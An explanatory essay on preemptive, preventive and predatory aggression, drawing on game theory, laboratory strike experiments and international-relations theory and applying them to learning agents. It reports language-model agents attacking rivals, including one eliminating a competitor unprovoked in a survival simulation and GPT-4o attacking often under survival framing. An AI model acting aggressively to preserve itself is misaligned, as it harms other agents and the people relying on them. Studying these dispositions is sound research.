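# When learning agents discover preemptive aggression in competitive environments

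## What counts as preemptive aggression by a learning agent?

A preemptive attack is one that an agent makes because it expects to be attacked soon and does better by striking first. The idea comes from the study of war, but over the past decade researchers have also seen artificial agents attack one another in simulated worlds. Some of these agents learn by trial and error, some plan ahead, and some are language models that receive a description of their situation and output an action. Some of the attacks appear preemptive, while others look more like attempts to take something from the victim, and an observer who sees only the attack often cannot tell which it was.

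Suppose two agents, A and B, share a patch of food that regrows at a steady rate, and each has a beam that temporarily knocks the other out of the game. If A fires at B to have the patch to itself, the attack is predatory, and A would gain just as much if B had no beam. If B has turned towards A and is about to fire, and A does better by firing first, the attack is preemptive. If B is harmless for now but will soon pick up a stronger beam, and A fires now because it still has the advantage, the attack is preventive. If A fires because B hit it earlier, the attack is retaliatory. Defensive fire, strictly speaking, responds to an attack already under way and stops when that attack stops.

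*Striking First*, a RAND study of American security policy, separates preemption from prevention by what the attacker wants. A preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. The study's model case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and its model case of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq. It groups the two as "anticipatory attack" because both use offensive means for defensive reasons. In its account, their appeal depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and how much the attacker gains by going first. A predatory attacker needs neither an expected attack nor an advantage from going first. Retaliation is close to preemption in motive. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, a laboratory study of conflict between groups of people, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk trace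 both to defensive intentions.

### Learners in a shared world

A reinforcement learner begins by acting more or less at random. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. In the food patch, the reward is 1 for each item eaten and 0 otherwise. The learner's policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, with a reward *t* steps from now multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, food eaten 25 steps from now counts for about 78% as much as food eaten now. Discounting matters for aggression because firing a beam brings no immediate reward, and any benefit comes later, while the rival is gone.

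Two agents learning in the same patch form a Markov game. The game has a set of states (where the agents and food are), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and both agents' actions, and a separate reward for each agent. Each agent often sees only the part of the state near it.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied conflict in games of this kind. Its agents were independent learners: each learned from its own rewards and treated the other as part of the environment. For every observation and action, each agent's neural network estimated *Q*, the discounted future reward to expect after taking that action. Training moved each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next observation. This procedure does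 not make A reason about what B believes or is learning. As B learns, A only observes gradual changes in how its environment behaves.

### Greed and fear

Four payoffs describe the food patch when it is reduced to a single choice between restraint and attack. *R* is what each agent gets when both show restraint. *T* is what an attacker gets from a restrained agent, *S* is what that restrained agent gets, and *P* is what each gets when both attack. Leibo and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma when *R* > *P*, *R* > *S*, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and agents have a motive to attack, which can be greed (*T* > *R*), fear (*P* > *S*), or both. The size of the greed motive is *T* − *R*, and that of the fear motive is *P* − *S*.

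Three standard games, which their paper sets side by side, show how the motives come apart.

| Game | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | Greed (*T* − *R*) | Fear (*P* − *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Chicken, A does better by attacking only if the other agent does not attack. If the other agent attacks, A does better to give way and get 1 instead of 0. In the Stag Hunt, A gets 3 instead of 4 for attacking a peaceful agent, so its only reason to attack is the suspicion that the other agent will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A does better by attacking whatever the other agent does.

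The games also differ in their Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing alone. In a research agenda on cooperation failures among AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation explains that mutual attack is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the Stag Hunt has a peaceful one and a hostile one. The Stag Hunt is therefore the natural model of preemption, because two agents who both prefer peace can still end up fighting over what each expects the other to do. The foundation also notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis used these games in 1978 to analyse the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safe make others less safe.

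"Greed" and "fear" are names for differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, states explicitly that the terms do not imply that organisations think or feel. It is wise to read the terms the same way for software, because a learner can respond to *P* − *S*, the difference called fear, without being afraid.

An agent in a Markov game follows a policy for a thousand steps rather than choosing once whether to attack, and that policy can be more or less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues therefore define the four payoffs over whole policies. They choose a measure of aggressiveness and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower one count as cooperative, policies above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. *R* is the long-run reward of two cooperative policies playing each other, *T* is the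 reward of a defecting policy against a cooperative one, and so on. If the four payoffs satisfy the inequalities above for some state of the game, the game is a sequential social dilemma. When they applied the method to Gathering, a game much like the food patch, most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas, so both greed and fear were present.

### Why counting attacks is not enough

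The measure of aggression in Gathering was the number of times an agent used its beam, divided by the time both agents were in play. This is a reasonable measure of how much agents fight, but a poor guide to why. An agent can get the same score whether it fires to eat alone, to avoid being knocked out, or only to shoot back.

Inspecting the learner also doesn't show whether it fires to gain food or to avoid being fired on, at least for the kind of learner Leibo and colleagues used. That learner gives firing a single value, which combines the food an agent gains while its rival is away with the turns it keeps because the rival can't fire back, and training never separates the two. Estimating *R*, *T*, *S* and *P* is more informative because it shows which motives the environment supplies, but when both are present, it doesn't show which one the learner needed to learn to fire.

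An experiment can separate preemptive attacks from attacks for gain by holding the food fixed, removing B's ability to attack, and measuring whether A attacks less. Disarming B removes the two outcomes in which B attacks, *S* and *P*, and leaves A to choose between *R*, where neither attacks, and *T*, where only A does. Any attacks A still makes are for gain.

The payoff matrices predict how an agent A that plays well should respond when the other agent can no longer attack. In the Stag Hunt, A should stop attacking, because its payoff is 4 if it cooperates and 3 if it attacks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A should keep attacking at the same rate because greed was reason enough, even though it also had cause for fear. In Chicken, A should attack more, since only the danger of a mutual attack was holding it back. A drop in the attack rate is therefore good evidence of fear, but the absence of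 a drop does not rule fear out.

People have taken this test in a "preemptive strike game" that Simunovic and colleagues devised in 2013 and *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes. Two players each start with 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds in which either may press a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen and costs the other player 1,000, and the other player can no longer strike back. If nobody presses, both keep all their money. If each player is equally likely to be quicker when both press, *P* is 950 yen, greed is −100 and fear is 450, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Almost half the players attacked, but when only one of the two had a working button, only 1 player in 26 attacked. This also rules out spite as the main explanation, because a player who just wanted to finish ahead of the other would still have had good reason to press.

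In the 2017 study, 176 students then played the two-sided game for smaller stakes. Each started with 1,000 yen, and a victim lost 500. By the same calculation, fear falls to 200 yen. Of these students, 19.3% attacked, compared with about 30% in the most comparable sessions of the earlier experiment. The drop is in the direction a fear account predicts, but a comparison between two separate experiments is weak evidence.

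The test probably won't be as clean with learning agents. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes the closest case, an experiment in which only one of twelve learners could fire a beam. Although the other eleven couldn't hurt it, the armed learner learned to use the beam to keep them out of a territory, where it then collected more food than they did. A learner can therefore learn to attack for gain alone, though the experiment doesn't show how much fear would have added.

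Several things can spoil the test:

- A policy that learned to shoot while B was armed may keep shooting out of habit once B is not. For learners, B has to be unarmed from the start of training.
- Disarming B also removes everything A might retaliate for. Only opening shots should count, those A fires before B has fired at all. *Striking First* draws a similar line when it sets apart "operational preemption", which means getting a blow in first during a war that has already begun.
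- The food supply may not stay fixed. Perolat and colleagues found that agents knocked out of the game relieve the pressure on the food. If B can't fire, A is never knocked out, more agents eat at once, and food gets scarcer. That could push up attacks for gain and hide a fall in attacks from fear.
- A drop does not separate preemption from prevention, because a permanently unarmed B is no threat now or later. To tell them apart an experimenter would have to vary *when* B gets its beam.

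Even a clean drop shows only that the threat mattered, not that attacking first was the better choice. That depends on how likely B was to attack. Attacking first has the higher expected payoff when the probability of being attacked is above a level called the strike threshold.

### What a disposition to attack can be

Psychologists use "disposition" to mean an underlying tendency that shapes how a person responds to others, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) applies the term in the same sense to language models. The word needs a precise definition for artificial agents because it refers to something different in each kind of agent.

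In a reinforcement learner, the disposition is the trained policy, which gives a probability of attacking for every observation. An experimenter can freeze the policy, run it a thousand times and test it in situations that did not occur in training. "Expecting to be attacked" means only that, in the agent's past experience, similar observations tended to come before a loss and firing tended to reduce that loss. We can also speak of the disposition of a training set-up, meaning how often training in a given environment produces aggressive policies when repeated from different random starts.

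Planners use a model of the environment, and sometimes of the other agents' goals, to compute the action that does best according to the model. A planner can attack without having any habit of attacking, because its actions depend on its goals, its beliefs and how far ahead it searches. If its estimate of B's intentions changes, it can stop attacking on the next move, without retraining. Planners are the easiest case for the test because an experimenter can often see the predicted attack that the planner was responding to.

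Language models are a less clear case. The model chooses an action based on a prompt that describes the situation, and its weights do not change while it plays, so it has not learned to attack in that environment the way a reinforcement learner has. It may adjust to events recorded in the prompt, but any tendency it starts with came from earlier training on other material.

A language-model agent will usually also give a reason for attacking, but that reason may not show whether the attack was preemptive. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of moral evolution, an agent facing scarce resources attacked another of its own type unprovoked. It reasoned that the other would compete with it for a "reproductive niche" and that it had to eliminate the other first. Although this reasoning sounds preemptive, no attack was imminent. The victim had not attacked, never hit back, and spent its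 turns trying to arrange joint hunts. The strike was therefore preventive at most, and arguably predatory, since eliminating a competitor is a gain in itself. The stated reason may also be unreliable. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* warns that the dispositions models claim in questionnaires may not carry over to their behavior.

How often a model attacks can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% when the prompt presented the scenario as a game instead of a struggle to survive, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50%. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's aggression may therefore reflect a real survival instinct. The results fit equally well with a more mundane explanation, that the model continues a survival story the way such stories tend to go.

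*EigenBench* (2025) had models judge one another's behaviour against a set of values. Across five models, each given five personas, the persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the model 21%. These scores do not measure aggression, but they suggest that a model's own tendencies affect its behaviour, though usually less than the prompt does. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which examined dozens of models with questionnaires and decision tasks, is more sceptical that such measurements reveal a model's own traits.

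A language model's disposition to strike first is best stated as its attack rate over a specified range of prompts, together with how much that rate changes when the wording changes but the payoffs do not. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes another check: push a system away from its usual behaviour, stop pushing, and see whether it returns. An agent that attacks only while its prompt contains a warning of danger would fail this check. An agent that passed could still be attacking for gain, so the experimenter would also have to disarm its rival and see whether it still attacks.

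## When does fear alone make it rational to strike first?

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. Its neighbours then feel less secure and gather power too, even if no group wants anything the others own.

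The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield argued in 1951 that state leaders had no prospect of overcoming their mutual suspicion. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, was less gloomy and asked when the dilemma is mild. Using the Prisoner's Dilemma, he concluded that cooperation is more likely when:

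- being exploited costs little (*S* is high)
- exploiting others gains little (*T* is low)
- mutual cooperation pays well (*R* is high)
- mutual conflict is costly (*P* is low)
- each side expects the other to cooperate.

He added that the dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over offence and when defensive postures look different from offensive ones.

### The strike threshold

A single inequality covers everything on Jervis's list. Suppose A thinks that B will attack with probability *p*. Then A's expected payoffs are:

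- if A attacks: *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*
- if A holds back: *pS* + (1 − *p*)*R*

Attacking is better when *p*(*P* − *S*) > (1 − *p*)(*R* − *T*). The left side is what A saves by attacking if B was going to attack, weighted by the chance of that. The right side is what A throws away by attacking if B was going to stay peaceful. If *R* > *T* and *P* > *S*, as in the Stag Hunt, this rearranges to

*p* > (*R* − *T*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

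The right-hand side is the strike threshold. Each of Jervis's four payoff conditions raises it, and his fifth condition lowers *p*.

In a Stag Hunt with *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, attacking a peaceful B lowers A's payoff by 1, and so does failing to attack a hostile B. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so A should strike only if it thinks B is more likely than not to attack. If *S* falls to −3 and the other payoffs stay the same, being caught off guard is much worse, and the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If A puts the chance of an attack at 30%, it should hold back in the first game (expected payoff 2.8, against 2.4 for striking) but strike in the second (2.4, against 1.9 for holding back), even though attacking a peaceful B is no more rewarding and B is no more likely to attack.

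If *T* is greater than *R*, and *P* is still greater than *S*, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A should attack even if it is certain that B won't, so fear isn't needed to explain the attack. In an experiment meant to show preemption, a successful attack must therefore have a lower payoff than peace.

The inequality also assumes that the four numbers cover everything A cares about, and it takes *p* as given. Determining *p* is harder because B is making the same calculation about A.

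### Can fear feed on itself?

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the research institute RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) described a homeowner with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, or may think the homeowner thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Schelling asked whether this can produce a "multiplier" between rational players, so that a small initial chance of attack grows as each side fears the other's fear.

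Schelling's first answer was that fear alone is not enough. In the version of his argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. A player therefore does better by attacking only if the other's probability of attacking is above 0.5. Each player also has a fixed probability, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, different real payoffs, or accident.

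If the probability is 0.2 for each player, a player whose opponent chooses peace expects 0.64 from choosing peace and 0.4 from choosing to attack. Both choose peace, and each player's chance of attacking stays at 0.2. If the probability is 0.8 for each, the expected values fall to 0.04 for peace and 0.1 for attacking, so both attack for certain. If only one player's probability is 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence. The player with the 0.8 probability expects this, so it attacks too.

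Either the known danger is enough to make one player strike, which makes further layers of "he thinks I think" unnecessary, or it isn't enough and both players can see that. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn.

This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that players will choose peace when they can both see that it is best for each of them. This rules out the hostile equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, in which each player attacks only because it expects the other to. Schelling admitted that this assumption is questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. The second is that the basic probabilities are public, but most real suspicion is about information that is not public.

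Schelling did find ways to get a multiplier, one of which is nervousness. If fright makes both the homeowner and the burglar more likely to shoot, each can see the other getting nervous and become more likely to shoot himself. Here fear changes the probability of shooting directly, without a decision about which action is best. A reinforcement learner whose policy gives a probability of firing, which training shifts slightly up or down, is in this respect more like the nervous homeowner than the calculating one.

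An imperfect warning system also produces a multiplier, even when both players calculate rationally. Such a system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. When the danger of attack rises, a sensible player acts on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. This increases the danger to the other player, who then acts on weaker evidence too. The process settles down if each side reacts only weakly to the other, and keeps escalating if the reactions are strong.

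Even when it settles, both sides end up with more false alarms than they would choose together. Schelling shows that the two sides would do best to agree to have no warning systems if they are equally likely to attack deliberately, must have identical systems, and value a successful surprise attack less than peace. He also shows that a player can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying for its enemy's warning system, because a rival that feels safe has less reason to shoot.

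### How private doubts unravel peace

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a survey of conflict theory, separates three sources of trouble that Schelling's chapter does not sharply distinguish. Misperception is imperfect observation of what an adversary does, as with the seagull. Mistrust is uncertainty about what kind of adversary it is. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how much it trusts you. In the survey's example, Athens could build up its navy believing that Sparta saw this as affirming the status quo, when Sparta saw it as aggression.

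Mistrust alone is enough to produce a multiplier. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models two players who each choose once between a peaceful action and an aggressive one, such as buying weapons in an arms race. Aggression has a cost that differs between players, and each player knows only its own. An aggressive player gets a bonus if the other is peaceful, while a peaceful player suffers a larger loss if the other is aggressive.

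Suppose the bonus is 1, the loss is 10, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 9.

1. Players with a cost below 1 attack whatever they expect, because the bonus exceeds the cost. They make up 1/9 of all players, or about 11%.
2. A player with a cost of 1.5 would rather have peace. But its strike threshold is only about 6%, and it faces at least an 11% chance of attack, so it attacks too. The same goes for everyone with a cost below 2.
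3. Now at least 2/9 of players attack, which is enough to tip everyone with a cost below 3.
4. Each further step adds another 1 to the cutoff, until everybody attacks.

Only one player in nine wants to fight for its own sake, but even the most reluctant players, with costs close to 9, end up attacking. They would keep the peace unless the chance of being attacked was almost 89%, but by then everyone else is attacking, so it is rational for them to attack too.

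If the costs are instead spread between 0 and 18, players with costs above 10 never attack, because attacking would cost them more than being a victim. The cutoff rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, and converges to 2. About 11% of players attack, compared with the 5.6% who would attack without fear. Fear doubles the attack rate but raises it no further. Schelling couldn't get this kind of multiplier when the probabilities were public.

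The model's most important prediction here is that peace depends on committed doves, players for whom aggression costs more than being a victim. Baliga and Sjöström show that without any doves, everyone attacks, however small the bonus is. A population with very few aggressors can therefore collapse into universal attack, while one with more aggressors can be mostly peaceful if it also has a good number of doves. The total collapse depends on the model's assumptions that players meet once, can't check each other's intentions, and follow a long chain of reasoning to its end.

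Talk can break the chain even when players can say anything without penalty and nothing holds them to their word. Every player wants the other to be peaceful and so has a reason to sound friendly, which makes it unclear why talk would help. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the most aggressive and the most peaceful players both send a friendly message, while those in between send a hostile one. The in-between players gain from this because they care most about knowing what the other will do. If both messages are hostile, neither player attacks, because each has learned that the other isn't a committed aggressor. If one is hostile and one friendly, both attack. If both are friendly, the peaceful players take the risk of trusting each other. When the bonus is small enough, nearly all meetings involve two friendly messages and end in peace.

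All of this applies when one side's aggression gives the other more reason to be aggressive. In a game like Chicken, where a clash is the worst outcome, Baliga and Sjöström note that uncertainty can instead restrain greed.

In their basic model, the two players' costs are independent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel, whose work they cite, study conflict using the theory of "global games", in which the players' information is closely related. In the pair's 2010 model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to stay at peace. Both observe the same conditions, such as how much peace is currently worth, but each with a small private error. Each group is therefore unsure what the other will do, and this *strategic risk* matters even when the errors are tiny.

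To see why, suppose A and B play a one-off Stag Hunt, and each attacks if its reading of conditions falls below the same cutoff. If A's reading is exactly at the cutoff, B's is about equally likely to be slightly higher or slightly lower, so A must put the probability *p* that B attacks at about 0.5. Peace therefore survives only where the strike threshold is above 0.5, even if both players are almost sure that peace is better for both. The first worked game above, with a threshold of 0.5, is the borderline case. The second, with a threshold of 0.2, ends in mutual attack.

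In their model, when both sides have the same information, larger arsenals make peace easier to keep because they make attacking less attractive. Under strategic risk, larger arsenals also make it worse to be caught unprepared, which lowers the threshold, so they can make peace either easier or harder to keep.

### What people do in the laboratory

These theories give the conditions under which fear is enough for a rational player to strike first, but people may not calculate this way. The preemptive strike game is a good test because we can compare the threshold implied by its payoffs with the rate at which people actually struck. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, sorted players into artificial groups made for the experiment and found that the strike rate did not depend on whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced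 Aggression* also found no effect of group membership.

*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) varied the number of people on each side by having 399 students play as individuals or in groups of three. Each of the four conditions had 50 decisions. Each person started with 500 yen. Striking first cost the striker 100 yen per person and the victim 400 yen per person. Players had five minutes to decide, during which groups could discuss the choice privately. Either side could then press a button to strike during a 30-second period.

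The table treats both players as equally likely to be faster when both press, and gives the payoffs in yen.

| Experiment | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | Strike threshold | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 950 | 18% | almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 700 | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 | 400 | 100 | 250 | 40% | 42% |

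In the first experiment, the chance of meeting a striker was well above the threshold, so striking was the better choice, with an expected payoff of about 1,175 yen compared with about 1,000 for holding back. The fear was justified, but only because so many others shared it. In the second, strikers could expect about 42 yen less than people who held back. In the third, the two choices paid almost the same. The strike rate doesn't fall consistently as the threshold rises, but these were separate experiments with different stakes and procedures, so the comparison is weak evidence of how sensitive people are to the threshold.

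Mifune and colleagues expected more strikes against groups, because people tend to see groups as more hostile than individuals. They found something else. Their test statistics imply these strike rates:

- an individual facing an individual: 42%
- an individual facing a group: 34%
- a group facing a group: 44%
- a group facing an individual: 72%

By the threshold, both sides of the unequal match usually chose wrongly. An individual facing a group had a 72% chance of being struck and should usually have struck first, but only about a third did. Most groups struck, although their chance of being struck was only 34%, below the 40% threshold. One possible explanation given in the study is that groups wrongly expected a frightened individual to shoot. Another is that groups felt more threatened because a single opponent could cost them 1,200 yen in total, although each member stood to lose only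 400.

Expectations predict strikes more directly than group size does. In *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017), 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students each played against someone from each of the three countries. Chinese students struck Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than Chinese ones, and Japanese students struck Chinese opponents 25 points more often than Japanese ones. American students struck opponents from all three countries at similar rates. In all three countries, students were more likely to strike foreign opponents when they expected more of those opponents to strike. Each additional percentage point in the expected share went with 4 to 6% higher odds of striking.

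The students' average expectations ranged from 34% (Chinese students facing other Chinese students) to 62% (Japanese students facing Chinese students). The same calculation as before gives thresholds of 25% for the Americans, about 20% for the Chinese and 18% for the Japanese. A student who cared only about money and held the average expectation should therefore have struck every time. Many students didn't, so they either had lower expectations than the average or accepted a risk above the threshold. The researchers also asked about expectations after the students had chosen, so some may have answered in a way that justified their choice, which weakens the evidence linking expectation to action.

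The same study has better evidence that the strikes were defensive. Students who had struck could switch to a second button that ended the threat but cost both sides the same small amount. More than half of them switched, whatever the opponent's nationality. Only 15% of all the Chinese students kept to the harmful button against a Japanese opponent, and 24% of the Japanese students did so against a Chinese one. Self-protection can't explain those choices, since the second button protected the students just as well at the same price. In a further experiment with 127 American adults, watching real television interviews that presented economic ties with China positively reduced strikes against Chinese opponents, and negative interviews increased them.

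Fear doesn't always lead to attacks, however. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, describes a group version of the game in which a potential threat made people feel intense fear and intense hope but did not change how often they struck. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk did observe preemptive strikes between groups, even though the groups were artificial and had no history of conflict.

In most of these games the players choose only once. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs play for many rounds under the threat of attack. Both players build up earnings, and in any round one can "deactivate" the other, who loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can never strike back. Striking brings no material gain, so two players who care only about money, and know this about each other, should never do it. In the most hostile case, up to 80% struck.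 Comparing four versions of the game, Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and found that mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. This looks like the spiral described by Baliga and Sjöström, except that almost none of the committed aggressors the players feared were real.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons in *Arms Races and Conflict*. Their 228 participants played in pairs for 13 rounds and could buy one "rocket" per round for 1 Australian dollar. A strike cost 1.50 dollars and worked only for the player with more rockets. If both players had the same number, a strike ruined both of them, and a player who struck with fewer rockets ruined only themselves.

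| Version | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and can see each other's stock | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| The same, but stocks are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, stocks visible | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same head start, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

The changes fit the threshold well. Hiding the stocks lowers *T*, because the attacker then risks ruining itself. Trade raises *R*, because a pair at peace can split 7 dollars each round instead of earning 1.70 to 3.40 dollars each from a lottery. A lead raises *T*, because it makes a successful strike certain. In the first version, one player took the lead in 17 pairs, and in nine of them the leader struck immediately.

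Most of these strikes weren't preemptive in the strict sense, though. A player who is behind can't harm the leader, so the leader faces no imminent attack. The leader may be striking to stop its rival from catching up, which is preventive, or to avoid spending more on rockets, which is closer to an attack for gain. The experiment shows that a visible lead is dangerous, but it doesn't identify which motive is responsible.

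*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a later study by the same researchers, removes the fear of attack. A declining player bargains with a rising one, and only the declining player can start a war, so all it has to fear is the worse bargain it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Participants still fought, but less often when the coming shift in power was smaller or when the rising player could bind itself to a later offer.

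## What does the offence-defence balance predict, and can it be measured?

An experimenter sets the payoffs *R*, *T*, *S* and *P* in a laboratory game, but between states they depend largely on geography and weapons. Jervis described the influence of geography and weapons with two variables: whether offence or defence has the advantage, and whether defensive postures look different from offensive ones. Offence has the advantage when a state can destroy its rival's army and take its land more easily than it can defend its own.

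Jervis split the first variable into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The answer mostly affects arms races. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to absorb the other side's attack. That mostly affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

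Together the two variables give four worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers and defenders look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and attacking is the best protection | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
| **Attackers and defenders look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, and peaceful states get some warning of it | Doubly stable |

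Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, mainly because its leaders wrongly believed that offence was strong. Trenches and machine guns gave defence an enormous advantage, and leaders who knew this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. He placed most of history in the top right of the table, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but states usually combine fortifications with armies that can also attack.

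A shift towards offence changes the payoffs, which lowers the strike threshold. Making defensive preparations recognisable changes *p*, the probability that each side assigns to being attacked, without changing the payoffs.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, expanded Jervis's argument into ten ways that easy conquest leads to war:

1. Aggression costs less and succeeds more often, which tempts even moderate states.
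2. Borders are hard to defend, so states expand to get safer ones.
3. States resist their rivals' expansion more fiercely, because a small gain can lead to a larger one.
4. Surprise attacks gain more, so preemptive war is more likely.
5. Shifts in relative strength matter more, so preventive war is more likely.
6. States more often act without warning and leave their rivals to accept the result or fight.
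7. They negotiate less and reach fewer agreements.
8. They keep their plans and forces more secret, so rivals miscalculate.
9. Arms races are faster and harder to control.
10. States buy more offensive weapons and make more offensive alliances, so conquest gets easier still.

Arithmetic explains the fourth item. Suppose a surprise attack can turn a state's 2-to-1 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. The surprise achieves little if attackers need 3 to 1 to conquer anything, but it decides the war if they need only 1.5 to 1.

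The list covers attacks with different motives. The first item describes predatory attacks. The second describes states that attack because they feel insecure, even though nobody is about to attack them. The fourth describes preemptive attacks and the fifth preventive ones. So if agents in a simulation fight more when attacking is easy, that supports the theory, but it isn't evidence that they fight from fear.

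Van Evera also argues that all ten dangers arise when leaders believe conquest is easy, even if it is not. In his three case studies (Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789), the perceived balance had larger effects than the real one. In experiments with learning agents, the experimenter can set the true balance exactly, but the agents act on learned estimates, which may be wrong.

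### Offensive advantage and first-strike advantage

Nuclear weapons show the difference between an offensive advantage and a first-strike advantage. When both sides keep their missiles on hidden submarines, each can easily destroy the other's cities and can do very little to protect its own, so in one sense offence has an overwhelming advantage. But a state gains nothing by striking first, because its victim can still retaliate. If the same warheads sit on bombers at exposed airfields, a first strike might destroy them, so the first-strike advantage is large.

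Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), worked out how large a first-strike advantage has to be to make peace impossible. He starts with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

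Now suppose that A and B are dividing something worth 1. A wins a war with probability *w*₁ if it strikes first and *w*₂ if B does. Fighting costs A *a* and B *b*. A will accept a share *x* only if *x* ≥ *w*₁ − *a*, which is what it expects from attacking. B will accept the remainder only if 1 − *x* ≥ (1 − *w*₂) − *b*, which means *x* ≤ *w*₂ + *b*. A share that satisfies both exists only if

*w*₁ − *w*₂ ≤ *a* + *b*.

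The gain in winning probability from striking first must not exceed the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 when it strikes first and 0.4 when it strikes second, and fighting costs each side 0.1. The advantage of striking first is then 0.3, which exceeds the combined costs of 0.2. A can expect 0.6 from attacking first, and B, which wins with probability 0.6 when it strikes first, can expect 0.5. To give up attacking, they would need shares totalling 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. Yet both would be better off with a deal than if they both attacked. If A's chance of winning is 0.55 when both attack at once, A expects 0.45 from that war and B expects 0.35, while a split of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B would give each of them 0.1 more.

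In terms of *R*, *T*, *S* and *P*, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the split just described, A gets 0.55 from peace (*R*) and 0.6 from attacking a peaceful B (*T*). Fearon calls this case preemptive war, but A has a motive to attack from greed as well as fear.

Doubling the costs to 0.2 each makes peace possible again, with any share for A between 0.5 and 0.6, but it doesn't remove the danger. At the same split, A's payoffs are *R* = 0.55, *T* = 0.5, *S* = 0.2 and *P* = 0.35. This is a Stag Hunt with a strike threshold of 25% for both sides. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve this kind of problem by talking. Baliga and Sjöström's model gives some reason to doubt this, because in it fear can spread even when nearly everybody prefers peace, and talk helps only indirectly.

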